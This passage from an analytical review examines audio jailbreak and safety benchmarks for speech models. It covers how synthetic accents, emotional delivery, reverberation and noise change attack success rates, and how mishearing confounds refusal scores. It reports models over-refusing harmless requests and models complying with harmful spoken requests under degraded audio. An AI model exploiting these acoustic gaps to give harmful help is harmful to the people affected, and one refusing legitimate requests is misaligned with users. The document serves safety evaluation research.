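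The comparison is also less precise than the number of recordings suggests. The English collection has about 520 spoken requests, roughly 29 per person, and each request was read by only one speaker. Native and non-native speakers therefore read different requests, some of which were probably harder to refuse. Suppose that 10% of spoken requests draw an unsafe answer and that answers to the same speaker have a correlation of 0.02, the invented value from the earlier example. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would then be about plus or minus 7 percentage points, and slightly wider after accounting for having only five native speakers.

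Savoldi and colleagues also compared men and women and found significant differences in two models, in opposite directions. GPT-realtime-2 gave worse answers to men ($|r|$ = 0.15) and Phi-4-Multimodal gave worse answers to women ($|r|$ = 0.14). The researchers see no consistent gender bias. If a few participants caused these differences, the same could be true of the small accent effects in Gemma 4 and Voxtral.

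### Why the accent results differ

The results for real speakers and accent-trained voices are broadly compatible. Real non-native speakers made little difference to most models in RedVox, and accent-trained voices made little difference in Roh and colleagues' study. The effects in *JALMBench* are larger for a few models, but they go in both directions. The results for the cross-language voices stand out from the rest.

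Differences in the models tested can't fully explain this. Qwen2-Audio was one of the five RedVox models for which the disadvantage for non-native speakers was negligible or not significant. Yet in Roh and colleagues' study, attacks on it succeeded 2.9% of the time with accent-trained voices, 11.7% with cross-language voices and 33.2% with the Japanese voice.

Different accents are a more serious possibility. Savoldi and colleagues recruited proficient English speakers from European institutions, so we can learn little from their results about Japanese or Arabic speakers, or about people still learning English. But Spanish and Portuguese voices also had high rates in the synthetic test, at 14.1% and 15.7%. If a Spanish accent alone raised the rate, RedVox's European volunteers might have shown some sign of it, though their first languages aren't listed.

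RedVox could also have missed a real effect. An increase of 9 points, like Qwen2-Audio's with cross-language voices, is only slightly larger than the margin of error in the example above. The typed follow-up may also have reduced the effect, because it gave the model part of every request as text, which an accent can't affect.

Synthesis artefacts are still the best explanation for most of the gap. They fit both the contrast between accent-trained and cross-language voices and the wide variation among the cross-language voices. Roh and colleagues, discussing the effects they added to the audio, also suggest that artefacts may have made the models more vulnerable to these voices. This evidence is indirect, and a matched comparison would be much more convincing. Japanese speakers could read the same 400 requests to the same five models, and listeners could judge whether the synthetic Japanese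 voices sound like any English speaker they have met. Neither Roh and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues report such a listening test.

### Emotion that listeners recognise

Synthetic emotion raises the same problem, but at least one large study includes a careful listening test. Feng, Liu and colleagues generated 8,320 harmful spoken requests from the 520 in AdvBench for *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (October 2025). Each original request has one neutral version and 15 emotional ones, covering anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness at low, medium and high intensity. The researchers used the synthesiser CosyVoice 2 to imitate the emotion in reference clips from CREMA-D while keeping the speaker's characteristics fixed.

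At least three annotators then labelled each clip, after first matching the official labels on at least 95% of a set of CREMA-D clips. The researchers kept a synthetic clip only if everyone agreed on its emotion and intensity, and otherwise generated it again. The annotators also checked that each clip sounded natural and matched the written request.

This is good evidence that people can recognise the intended emotion, but weaker evidence that the clips sound like people who feel it. The references came from actors, and annotators could take part only if their idea of what each emotion sounds like matched CREMA-D. Requiring unanimous agreement also removes ambiguous clips, although real emotion is often ambiguous.

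The effect of emotion varied between the ten models. The gap between a model's highest and lowest attack success rates across the six emotions ranged from 0.25 points for Qwen2.5-Omni to 12.5 points for the smaller SALMONN model. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful answers to 3.3% of neutral requests and 8.0% of angry ones. No emotion had the highest attack success rate for every model, and SpeechGPT and the smaller SALMONN gave harmful answers most often to neutral speech.

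Feng and colleagues conclude that medium emotional intensity often poses the greatest risk. They tested this only for each model's most dangerous emotion, and just five of the ten models had their highest rate of harmful answers at medium intensity. Some of those peaks were tiny, such as DeSTA2.5-Audio's, where medium and low intensity differed by one request in 520. Intensity had the clearest effect on MiniCPM-o-2.6, which gave harmful answers to 19 requests in moderately angry speech and 88 in very angry speech.

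The clips differ in speed as well as emotion. Disgusted clips averaged 8.35 seconds and fearful ones 6.98 seconds, although the words were the same. Disgust was the most dangerous emotion, or tied for most dangerous, in the larger SALMONN model and both Gemini models, and slower speech may be part of the reason.

Feng and colleagues report no word error rates, so we don't know how well a machine could understand the emotional clips. The smaller SALMONN model's results suggest that it sometimes misunderstood them. With angry speech, it refused less often (its non-refusal rate rose from 82.7% to 91.3%) but also gave harmful help less often (its attack success rate fell from 34.2% to 22.3%), as we would expect if it had misunderstood more of the requests.

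### Six styles of delivery

Qian and Li tried to control the acoustics more closely in their July 2026 study. They used Microsoft's Azure synthesiser to read 100 harmful requests in six styles, then removed five requests for problems such as transcription errors. They evened out the volume and measured the pitch and speed of each style. The table gives their results for Qwen2-Audio, with one clip per request in each style.

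| Style | Harmful answers (of 95) | Words per minute | Variation in pitch, relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Panic | 38 | 185 | 2.4 |
| Anger | 35 | 175 | 1.8 |
| Fast | 32 | 235 | 1.1 |
| Commanding | 29 | 140 | 0.9 |
| Whisper | 28 | 120 | 0.4 |

The increases are far too large to be chance, and all six styles use the same voice except the commanding one, for which the usual voice couldn't go low enough. The study is therefore strong evidence that the delivery of a synthetic voice can change how often this model gives harmful answers to the same words.

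The evidence that emotion causes the change is much weaker. Fast speech isn't an emotion, but it led to almost as many harmful answers as anger. Whispering was slower and flatter than neutral speech, and panic was faster and more varied, yet both led to many more harmful answers. The simplest common factor is that all five styles differ from ordinary neutral speech. Qian and Li similarly suggest that models may have had too little safety training on unusual delivery. They acknowledge that each style changes several acoustic features at once, and that some differences in recognition may remain after their checks.

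They also compared the effects of emotional wording and emotional delivery. Emotional wording in a flat voice drew harmful answers to 11 of the 95 requests. Neutral wording drew them for 44, counting a request if any of the six delivery styles succeeded, and combining emotional wording with emotional delivery raised this only to 48. Since the 44 allows six attempts per request, it is fairer to compare panic's 38 with neutral speech's 4. Keeping the words fixed helps isolate the effect of delivery, but it makes the speech less realistic because a frightened person would probably also choose different words.

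Qian and Li confirmed with measurements that the styles differ acoustically, but they don't report asking listeners whether the panicked voice sounded panicked. Their labels therefore have less support than those of Feng and colleagues. Results for Qwen2-Audio also differed sharply between the two studies. In Feng and colleagues' 2025 study, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of neutral requests, 1.2% of angry ones and 1.5% of fearful ones. In Qian and Li's study, the figures were 4.2% for neutral speech, 36.8% for anger and 40.0% for panic.

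Both groups used AdvBench, though Qian and Li also used HarmBench, and their rates for neutral speech are fairly close. Differences in the requests or scoring are therefore unlikely to explain a gap of more than 35 points for angry speech. The synthesiser is a more likely cause, since CosyVoice 2 imitated an actor's recording while Azure applied preset changes to a stock voice, and these methods may produce very different kinds of "anger". Running the same model on both sets of clips, with the same instructions and judge, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the audio.

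Qian and Li's small human pilot offers some support for their synthetic results. The three speakers' coached panic drew harmful answers 41.7% of the time and their commanding tone 31.7%, compared with synthetic rates of 40.0% and 30.5% for Qwen2-Audio. But the panic was acted, and the pilot lacks a neutral baseline. The same speakers could provide one by reading the 20 prompts neutrally, which would take only 60 more recordings.

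## Rooms, microphones and background noise

Synthetic test audio usually goes into the model as a file. A user's voice first crosses a room, mixes with other sounds and passes through a microphone, and a phone or network may then compress it. These steps make up the channel. The transfer argument holds only if the tested channels, like the tested voices, cover those of real users.

| Test audio | Voice | Room and noise | Microphone |
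|---|---|---|---|
| Clean synthetic file | Software | None | None |
| File with simulated effects | Software or a recorded person | Calculated | Calculated or none |
| Loudspeaker playback | Software or a recorded person | Real | Real |
| Live speech | A person on the spot | Real | Real |

Jailbreak tests that go beyond clean synthetic files usually add simulated effects. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker instead brings in a real room and a real device while keeping the clip identical for every model. But a loudspeaker doesn't spread sound quite as a mouth does, and it doesn't react to its surroundings the way people do when they raise their voices and lean towards the phone in a noisy café.

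### How software imitates a room

Speech reaches a microphone directly and then again, many times over, after bouncing off the walls and furniture. An impulse response is a record of everything the microphone would pick up from a single sharp click. Software can treat speech as a long series of clicks of different sizes and add up their responses, an operation called convolution:

$$y(t) = \sum_{k \ge 0} h(k)\,x(t-k)$$

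Here $x$ is the clean speech, $h(k)$ is the strength of the sound arriving $k$ time steps after the click, and $y$ is the speech as heard in the room. If $h$ has only one reflection, the result is a simple echo. A real room has thousands of reflections, which blur each sound into the next.

Reverberation time, the usual measure of this blurring, is how long the sound takes to fall by 60 decibels (dB), or to a millionth of its energy. In one office that *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) used to test speech recognisers, it was about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls, 0.6 with furniture and 0.3 with sound-absorbing panels.

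Distance matters too, because the direct sound gets weaker relative to the reflections as the speaker moves away from the microphone. Tay and colleagues therefore treat far-field speech as a separate condition from reverberation. Chen and colleagues simulated far-field speech by filtering out high frequencies, which leaves out the reflections. A "far-field" test can therefore differ considerably from one paper to another.

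Background noise is simpler, since software just adds it to the speech. Its level is given by the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_t y(t)^2}{\sum_t n(t)^2}$$

where $n$ is the noise. At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal energy, and at 10 dB the speech has ten times as much. Saini and colleagues measure the ratio after adding the room and count only the moments when someone is speaking, so that pauses don't distort it.

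How hard the audio is to understand depends on the type of noise as well as the signal-to-noise ratio. *Oído* (2026), which describes a small speech recogniser for a five-dollar chip, reports tests with several noises at 5 dB. Car noise raised the word error rate by less than 0.3 percentage points, while cafeteria noise, which includes other people talking, raised it by 4.7 to 6.0 points.

Performance can also hold up well in mild noise and then drop sharply as the noise gets louder. In *TELEVAL* (2025), a general benchmark for spoken conversation in Chinese, 11 speech models averaged 58 on clean audio. With babble (many voices at once), they averaged 57 at 10 dB, 53 at 5 dB, 45 at 0 dB and 22 at −5 dB. A safety test at one mild noise level is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a louder place.

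### How closely simulated rooms match real ones

Saini and colleagues recorded 15 people in an echo-free chamber and used software to make the speech sound as if it had been recorded in 14 furnished rooms. The 15 leading recognisers had an average word error rate of 4.4% on the original recordings. In the rooms, it was 10.1% with little noise and 41.3% with a lot. The recognisers were within 2 percentage points of each other on the clean speech but almost 30 points apart in the noisiest condition.

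They also compared calculated impulse responses with ones measured in the office. The average word error rate was 27.7% with the calculated responses and 29.0% with the measured ones. The typical gap for a single recogniser was 1.7 points, but some less robust recognisers had gaps of up to 12.7 points. The close averages are encouraging for simulation, but they come from one office, and seven of the eight researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

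The comparison is also limited because both versions used convolution on the same recordings and differed only in the source of the impulse response. No speech was recorded in the office for this test. The recordings also had unusually few flaws, because the researchers had discarded 26% of the originals for slips of the tongue, hesitations and other defects.

Simulated noise can be harder for models than real noise. In *SCENEBench* (2026), models identified background sounds better in real recordings than in synthetic mixtures, with one accuracy measure rising from 39.6% on the mixtures to 72.0% on the recordings. This was partly because real background sounds often stopped and started, while the synthetic ones covered the whole clip. Tuncer and colleagues had a similar problem in their Turkish experiments, where adding the original recording's channel made some voice clones too hard to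 recognise.

### Reverberation and harmful answers

Roh and colleagues applied simulated effects to harmful requests in their 2025 study of accents and languages. They used three impulse responses, from the acoustics of a Teisco guitar, an ordinary room with a reverberation time of about 0.6 seconds, and a railway setting. They also added a single echo and an imitation of whispering. The table gives attack success rates in percent for ordinary American English, with averages recalculated from the five models. The word error rates are for the recogniser Whisper, not the five models.

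| Effect | Word error rate | Qwen2-Audio | DiVA | MERaLiON | MiniCPM | Ultravox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 1.92 | 0.96 | 4.90 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 2.02 |
| Whispering | 0.092 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 5.10 | 1.83 | 1.35 | 2.16 |
| Echo | 0.093 | 2.69 | 1.63 | 5.10 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 2.52 |
| Guitar | 0.162 | 22.88 | 14.62 | 17.98 | 17.98 | 14.62 | 17.62 |
| Room | 0.377 | 11.54 | 24.81 | 44.04 | 30.38 | 27.50 | 27.65 |
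| Railway | 0.476 | 15.38 | 32.69 | 44.04 | 23.56 | 26.54 | 28.44 |

The paper's main text highlights the guitar result, a rise from about 2% to 17.62%. The room result is more relevant because people use assistants in rooms, and it is worse, at 27.65%. The 25.64% printed in the paper as the room average is actually the average increase over clean audio.

Some of the figures look like copying errors. In the guitar row, two pairs of models have identical rates, and MERaLiON has the same rate for the room and the railway. The Spanish results are more suspicious because four of the five models have exactly the same rates for whispering as for the railway, although Whisper's word error rate was 0.05 for one and 0.80 for the other. The English increase doesn't depend on any single model, since the room average is still 23.6% without MERaLiON, but the individual entries need checking against the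 original data.

The room may also be harsher than "ordinary" suggests. Whisper got more than a third of the words wrong in it, even though the voice was clear and there was no added noise. The rooms that Saini and colleagues simulated had a similar average reverberation time, and recognisers had an average word error rate of 10.1% there when noise was low. Their office was harder, at 28% to 29%, but still easier than this room. The comparison is rough because the sentences and recognisers differ, but the result probably applies better to someone speaking from across a room than to someone holding a phone.

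Reverberation also removed the difference between the two kinds of synthetic accent in the same study. In the simulated room, the average rate was about 32% for voices trained on accented English and 27% for voices trained on other languages. Ultravox gave harmful answers to the Japanese voice less often in the room (8.8%) than on clean audio (19.1%). Degraded audio can therefore change which voices appear risky, and a test that varies accent only on clean audio would miss this.

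### Harmful help or answers to garbled audio?

Whispering and echo left most words recognisable and hardly changed the English results, whereas the three reverberation effects garbled more words and sharply raised jailbreak rates. This may be because a model misses the word that would have triggered a refusal but still catches enough of the request to help with it. Or the model may answer some other question, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, may wrongly label the answer unsafe.

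One of the paper's examples supports the second reading. The request was for a fake news article that could cause panic. With guitar reverberation added, Qwen2-Audio replied in Italian with a cheerful news item about an update to the card game Hearthstone, and the judge labelled the reply unsafe. The model seems to have recognised the request for a news article and missed the rest.

The Portuguese results raise the same doubt on a larger scale. In the simulated room, Whisper's word error rate was 0.946, yet the judge labelled about 25% of the models' answers unsafe. The models probably could not have given that much relevant help if they had recognised the speech as poorly as Whisper did, and all five use parts of some version of Whisper. However, a few clips for which Whisper invented long transcripts could have inflated the error rate, so many of the other requests may have been clearer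 than the average suggests.

Roh and colleagues checked the judge by hand, but the error rates they report are for audio with the echo effect, in five languages other than English. On average, the judge labelled 1.6% of the answers unsafe when they were harmless. Such errors would have to be about 16 times as common to account for the whole increase in the English room test. That seems unlikely for clear answers, but less unlikely for answers to requests that the model barely understood.

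There is also some evidence that the models really did comply with harmful requests. Roh and colleagues gave four of the models a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, with examples, and repeated the guitar test in German and Italian. The rates fell by 5 to 20 points in three models and rose slightly in MiniCPM. This suggests the three models recognised at least some of the requests as harmful, though the instruction could also have made them more cautious about whatever they thought they heard.

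The results are therefore good evidence that strong reverberation makes these models refuse less often, but they don't show how much more help the models give with harmful requests. Checking a few hundred of the English room answers by hand would do much to settle this.

### Noise that leaves the words clear

Wang and colleagues tested harmful requests as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as synthetic speech with varied voices and backgrounds. They mixed recorded public noise or classical music into 30% of the varied clips, at 40% of the voice's amplitude (roughly 8 dB quieter). Without a jailbreak, the models refused about as often in speech as in text, though Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in clean English audio (92.1%) than in text (82.5%).

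This doesn't contradict the reverberation results, because Wang and colleagues discarded any synthesised clip with a word error rate above 5%. The filter suits a study of whether models refuse intelligible requests, but it excludes the conditions in which Roh and colleagues found the largest increases. The filtered results therefore don't show whether models are safe over a bad phone line.

### Audio without a spoken request

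The typed requests in RedVox remove the problem of misheard words. Savoldi and colleagues paired them with six-second clips of silence, ambient noise or babble, taking the noises from an existing collection, MUSAN.

Most of the open models did worse with a clip than with the same text alone, and Voxtral's share of controversial or unsafe answers rose by up to 20 percentage points. Qwen3-Omni was the exception, since only one kind of clip raised its share. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Omni, which may help explain why they saw so little loss in moving from text to audio.

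The comparison isolates the effect of having any audio in the prompt. The harmful words were typed, so mishearing can't explain the increase. Silence also had an effect, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps these models learned to refuse mainly from text-only examples, and adding any audio clip makes the prompt less like those examples.

When a study finds that a model gives more harmful answers to spoken requests than to typed ones, part of the difference may come from the mere presence of audio. Text with a silent clip is therefore a better baseline than text alone for measuring what the voice adds.

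However, RedVox's typed condition does not test noise that covers speech, because the babble accompanies a written request that the model can read perfectly. A user in a busy café has to be heard over the noise. Testing that would require mixing the same noises into RedVox's spoken requests at several signal-to-noise ratios.

### Real rooms and devices

Published jailbreak tests with physical devices come mainly from attack research, such as *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), and measure how well a particular attack works rather than how a model responds to ordinary speakers. RedVox comes closer to everyday use because its volunteers made their own recordings through a website. Savoldi and colleagues removed 32 recordings with problems such as microphone failures, but they don't break down the results by room or device, so nobody can separate the effect of the channel from their averages.

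A test of the model alone can also miss safeguards in the finished product. OpenAI ran a separate classifier on transcripts of both the user's speech and GPT-4o's reply, which blocked some harmful content. Noise could weaken the check on the user's speech by corrupting its transcript, while leaving the check on the reply intact. Measuring how much protection remains would require testing the whole product with audio from a real microphone.

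Background sound can change which response is correct. *AOR-Bench* (2026) includes requests that sound harmful until the background reveals a legitimate reason for them, and Wang and colleagues tested requests that become inappropriate when a child is audible nearby. A judge given only the written request would miss this context. Researchers who add noise to a jailbreak test should choose sounds that don't alter the meaning, or give the judge a description of the scene.

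Simulation is the best tool for finding the level of noise or reverberation at which a model's refusals start to fail, because researchers can run the same clip through dozens of settings. It can also spare volunteers from repeating harmful requests in every room. They could record each request once in a quiet place, and software could simulate the rooms, as in the tests by Saini and colleagues.

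But Saini and colleagues found that close match in word error rates, and refusals might not match as well. Simulation also leaves out the way people change their speech in noise and, unless researchers model it, the processing phones use to suppress noise and even out the volume. To check how much this matters, some of the volunteers could repeat a small set of requests into ordinary phones in a kitchen, a car and a busy office. If the refusals and harmful answers differed from those in the simulated versions, the simulated rates would need correcting before anyone applied them to real users.

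## Telling a refusal from a misheard request

A gap in scores between human and synthetic voices could mean that the model refuses requests in one kind of voice more often, or only that it recognizes the words more accurately in one kind. The last premise of the transfer argument, that the score measures refusal and not comprehension, rules out the second explanation.

### Four outcomes

Take the request about picking a lock. The model either understands it or doesn't, and the answer is either harmful or harmless.

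| Outcome | Example | Successful attack? | Non-refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood and refused | The model declines to explain lock-picking | No | No |
| Understood and complied | It explains lock-picking | Yes | Yes |
| Misunderstood and harmless | It explains how to pick a rock for the garden | No | Usually |
| Misunderstood and harmful | It explains how to pick a pocket | Yes | Yes |

Savoldi and colleagues call the third outcome "safe by accident." The model usually talks about something else, but it may ask the user to repeat the question or refuse a request the user didn't make.

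How common the fourth outcome is depends on what "misunderstood" means. In RedVox, only 0.34% of all answers were unrelated to the request and also unsafe or controversial. *Safety for Whom?* counts a request as understood only if the model can identify both what the user wants to do and what harm could follow. By that standard, the small model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B misunderstood 62.6% of the harmful requests and helped with them anyway. But it could identify the requested action 75.3% of the time, so it had mostly heard the request and missed the danger. Missing the danger is a safety problem in any voice, so the narrower meaning is more useful for comparing voices. Here, "understood" means that the model worked out what the user was asking for.

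The attack success rate combines understood and misunderstood requests:

$$P(H) = P(U)\,P(H \mid U) + P(M)\,P(H \mid M)$$

The test measures $P(H)$, which is how often the model gives a harmful answer ($H$), whether or not it understood the request. Most people who read a safety score want to know $P(H \mid U)$, which is how often the model gives a harmful answer when it has understood the request ($U$).

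### Why the two common scores err in opposite directions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model understands 98% of harmful requests in voice A and complies with 10% of those. In voice B, it understands 80% and complies with 12% of those. In both voices, it refuses the other requests it understands and gives a harmless answer that isn't a refusal to every request it misunderstands.

| | Voice A | Voice B |
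|---|---|---|
| Understood and refused | 88.2% | 70.4% |
| Understood and complied | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| Misunderstood and harmless | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| **Attack success rate** | **9.8%** | **9.6%** |
| **Non-refusal rate** | **11.8%** | **29.6%** |

The model is slightly more willing to help voice B, but its attack success rate is slightly lower with that voice, and its non-refusal rate is about two and a half times as high. Misheard requests lower the attack success rate because a confused answer contains no harmful help, and they raise the non-refusal rate because a confused answer is not a refusal.

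Safety that comes from mishearing also tends not to last, because the speaker can repeat the request more clearly. If the model would also comply with 12% of the misheard requests once it heard them correctly, voice B's attack success rate would rise from 9.6% towards 12% as the speaker tried again, and would end up above voice A's.

In this example, the difference between the two scores is exactly the share of requests that the model misunderstood. The scores also set limits on how often the model would have complied if it had understood every request. With voice B, it would have complied with 9.6% of requests if it had refused all the misheard ones, and with 29.6% if it had complied with them all. For voice A, the limits are 9.8% and 11.8%, so mishearing causes much less uncertainty.

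With real models, the subtraction is only a rough guide. Peng and colleagues note that Gemini-2.0 and SALMONN often answered just "Sure" or "Yes, I can help you". These answers are neither harmful nor refusals, but a model that understood the request perfectly could still give them. A search for stock phrases can cause the opposite error by counting "Sorry, I cannot hear you" as a refusal. A large change in the difference is still a warning. In Feng and colleagues' 2025 study, for example, the difference increased by about 20 points when the smaller SALMONN model was given angry instead of neutral speech.

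### Accidental safety in published results

RedVox's judge labelled each answer for relatedness, or whether the model had understood the request, to identify answers that were safe only by accident. These made up 9.9% of GPT-realtime-2's answers, compared with less than 5% for every other model. The figure was highest in German, at about 16%. GPT-realtime-2 also had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, so some of its apparent safety came from misunderstanding requests.

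Which model looks safer depends on how misunderstood requests are counted. Based on the percentages published for each label, GPT-realtime-2 understood and discouraged about 85% of requests, and Qwen3-Omni about 88%. This comparison is harsh because it treats every misunderstanding as a safety failure. Among the requests that each model understood, GPT-realtime-2 discouraged about 94% and Qwen3-Omni about 89%. GPT-realtime-2 therefore still looks safer, provided that it would have treated the requests it misunderstood in much the same way.

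Most RedVox requests are typed, so the 9.9% does not measure how often speech was misheard. Some of the unrelated answers may have been reactions to the accompanying sound clip. Mishearing better explains the extra accidental safety among non-native speakers of English, since that comparison used only spoken requests.

*JALMBench* reports that plain harmful requests succeeded on average 17.0% of the time as text and 21.5% in the default synthetic voice. For two models, however, the rate was lower with audio than with text. It fell from 29.8% to 20.7% for SpeechGPT and from 56.1% to 27.2% for Spirit LM. Taken at face value, these drops mean that both models are safer with spoken requests.

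Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the two models' poor performance with audio. They also gave the models 455 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, read aloud by Google's TTS service. SpeechGPT answered 3.3% correctly and Spirit LM 9.7%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models must often have failed to choose an option. The scores therefore reflect both how well a model follows instructions and how well it recognizes speech.

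SALMONN's results are a reason not to assume that a model that fails the questions also misheard the harmful requests. It answered only 2.6% of the questions correctly, fewer than either of the other two models, but its attack success rate was 38.2% with text and 38.6% with audio, so it must have understood many of the spoken requests. The questions averaged 18.9 seconds, while the harmful requests averaged only 12 words, so a model could fail the questions and still understand the requests.

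The formula gives a rough estimate of how much mishearing the explanation requires. If SpeechGPT was equally willing to help in text and audio, understood every written request, and never gave a harmful answer to a misheard request, it would have understood about 69% of the spoken requests (20.7/29.8). For Spirit LM, the figure would be about 48%. Both figures are plausible for weak audio models, but Peng and colleagues didn't measure comprehension of the harmful requests themselves.

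Excluding these two models widens the average gap between text and audio from 4.5 to 9.2 points, although most of that comes from LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0. The excluded models also weaken the matched comparison between human and synthetic voices. SpeechGPT's rates for the two kinds of voice were almost identical, but this may partly be because it misunderstood both about equally often.

In text, too, a harmless answer may be a failure rather than a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes an audit of models that answered harmful requests using retrieved web pages in several languages. Of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four small models, only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer. In larger and commercial models, refusals made up 70.4%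 to 90.9% of the non-harmful answers, depending on the language. Accidental safety is probably a bigger problem for weak models, including many of the open speech models in published tests.

### Checking what the model understood

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that take sound and images, also found that some answers were rated "safe" only because the model had misunderstood the input. It recommends checking comprehension before scoring safety. Different ways of checking comprehension can give different results for the same answer.

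The easiest way to tell them apart is to run a separate speech recogniser over the test audio. This can catch badly garbled clips, but the recogniser may mishear clips that the tested model understands, or the reverse, just as recognisers disagree with each other over synthetic speech. Peng and colleagues considered transcribing their audio so that a safety filter could screen the requests, but gave up because a recogniser couldn't accurately transcribe some clips with altered speed, pitch or noise. The speech models still gave harmful answers to altered versions of many requests.

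A wrong transcript does more damage if the judge relies on it, as RedVox's judge relied on Whisper's. Suppose Whisper writes "rock" while the tested model correctly hears "lock" and refuses. The judge receives a strange refusal to discuss rocks and may label it unrelated. If Whisper and the model both hear "rock", the judge receives a sensible answer about rocks and labels it safe and understood, so the results don't show that the answer was safe only because the model misheard the request. Such shared mistakes are plausible because many speech models, including four of the ten open models in *JALMBench*, process audio with part of Whisper.

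The first kind of error probably doesn't explain GPT-realtime-2's high rate. The judge saw the same transcripts with all eight models' answers, and fewer than 1% of the answers from Voxtral and Gemini 3.1 Pro-Preview were safe by accident. If bad transcripts had often made good answers look unrelated, those two models would have had high rates too. The second kind of error is harder to rule out. Giving the judge the sentence the speaker meant to read, corrected for any slips, would avoid both errors.

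Another approach is to ask the tested model to repeat the request. This checks the model itself, but repeating speech is a separate skill from understanding it. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine speech models on harmful requests in five European languages and in mixtures of them, and also measured the models' general listening abilities. SALMONN scored only 3.8% for transcription but matched 54% of spoken sentences to the correct topic out of seven, compared with about 14% for guessing. A repetition test would class almost every request to SALMONN as misunderstood, including many that it had understood well enough to answer.

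Models may also correct what they heard. When Ceccatelli and colleagues inserted invented words into the requests, GPT-4o replaced them with plausible real words 96.8% of the time. A repetition that looks accurate might therefore include words the model guessed.

Researchers have to ask the model what it heard in a separate conversation, because the question can change the model's behaviour. Ceccatelli and colleagues tested a defence that required the model to restate unclear requests in English and confirm their intent before answering. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 10.8% to 89.3% on harmless requests, but by only 1.6 percentage points on harmful ones. A neutral instruction to repeat the words might have a smaller effect, but a safety test shouldn't depend on that.

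*Safety for Whom?* tests comprehension with separate questions about the meaning of a request instead of its exact words. The model has to say what the user wants to do, and then whether and how it could cause harm. This is fairer to models that understand speech but transcribe it badly. The results also show that a refusal isn't proof of understanding. VITA-1.5 refused 26.0% of the requests, but it failed the comprehension questions for more than four fifths of those it refused. Part of the failure was in recognising harm, but VITA-1.5 also identified the requested action only 33.7% of the time.

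A relatedness label doesn't require a second query because the judge works from the answer the model has already given. Human annotators in RedVox agreed closely on relatedness (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the judge matched them well. But only nine of the 250 answers checked were unrelated, which is too few to show how reliably the judge identifies such answers. The label is also less informative for refusals, since "I can't help with that" fits almost any harmful request. If VITA-1.5 refuses without understanding, a judge that sees only the answer will probably count the request as understood.

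Even people find it hard to tell an off-topic answer from partial help. Ceccatelli and colleagues label each answer as a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection, meaning an irrelevant answer that isn't a refusal. Two human annotators disagreed on 24 of 180 answers, and 21 of those disagreements were between deflection and harmful. Researchers need to make this distinction to remove misheard requests from an attack success rate.

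Savoldi and colleagues had also planned a refusal label but dropped it from their main results. A model that argues against a stereotype has engaged with the request, so the label would count that ideal answer as a non-refusal.

### Harmless requests as a control

Researchers can also mix in harmless requests of similar length and topic, spoken in the same voice. If the model answers these sensibly, it can evidently make out the speaker's words. If it refuses them about as often as the harmful ones, its refusals are weak evidence of safety.

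*SpeechJBB* contains 100 harmful requests and 100 matching harmless ones from JailbreakBench, all in synthetic speech. The table gives percentages averaged over the five languages and ten mixed pairs. The figures for harmless requests are recalculated from the defence experiment's published results.

| Model | Harmful: refused | Harmful: harmful answer | Harmless: refused | Harmless: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
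| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.4 | 4.8 | 21.5 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3n | 89.1 | 8.2 | 45.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.0 | 8.6 | 19.0 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81.1 | 12.1 | 17.5 | 72.9 |
| SALMONN | 78.1 | 17.7 | 65.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 66.0 | 29.2 | 15.5 | 74.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 57.9 | 25.4 | 29.3 | 45.7 |
| Voxtral | 44.9 | 48.3 | 7.2 | 83.4 |

Gemma 3n did slightly better than GPT-4o on harmful requests, but it refused more than four times as many harmless ones. SALMONN refused 78.1% of harmful requests and 65.0% of harmless ones, so most of its refusals probably had little to do with whether the request was harmful. Voxtral answered most of the harmless requests and nearly half of the harmful ones, which poor speech recognition can't explain.

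Ceccatelli and colleagues count an empty answer as a refusal, on the grounds that silence suggests the model has declined. But Gemma 3n also gave no answer to 91.0% of spoken school maths problems, which it had no reason to refuse, so some of its refusals may be failures of the same kind. Counting empty answers separately would show how many refusals are in doubt.

When Ceccatelli and colleagues mixed two languages other than English in one sentence, the models deflected 16.7% of harmless requests, up from 4.6% for single-language speech, so they understood less. Yet harmful answers to harmful requests also rose, from 16.4% to 20.9%. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that misunderstanding alone would have reduced harmful answers, so the models' safety training must have failed. The rise is larger when deflected requests are left out, from about 17% to 23%, which strengthens their argument.

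This argument treats understanding as all or nothing, but a model might miss only the word that would have triggered a refusal, as with reverberation. Ceccatelli and colleagues suggest something similar for the requests with invented words, where models seemed to stop recognising the dangerous terms but kept enough context to comply. Harmless controls can't detect this, because they contain no dangerous word to miss. The controls may also be easier to hear than harmful requests that contain unusual terms such as drug names.

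Refusing a harmless request isn't always a comprehension failure either. The model may have understood it and been too cautious, which researchers call over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* measures this with its harmful-sounding requests that the background makes legitimate. The 12 models refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of these. To reward models that refuse only when they should, the benchmark combines two rates:

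$$\text{score} = \frac{2R(1-O)}{R + (1-O)}$$

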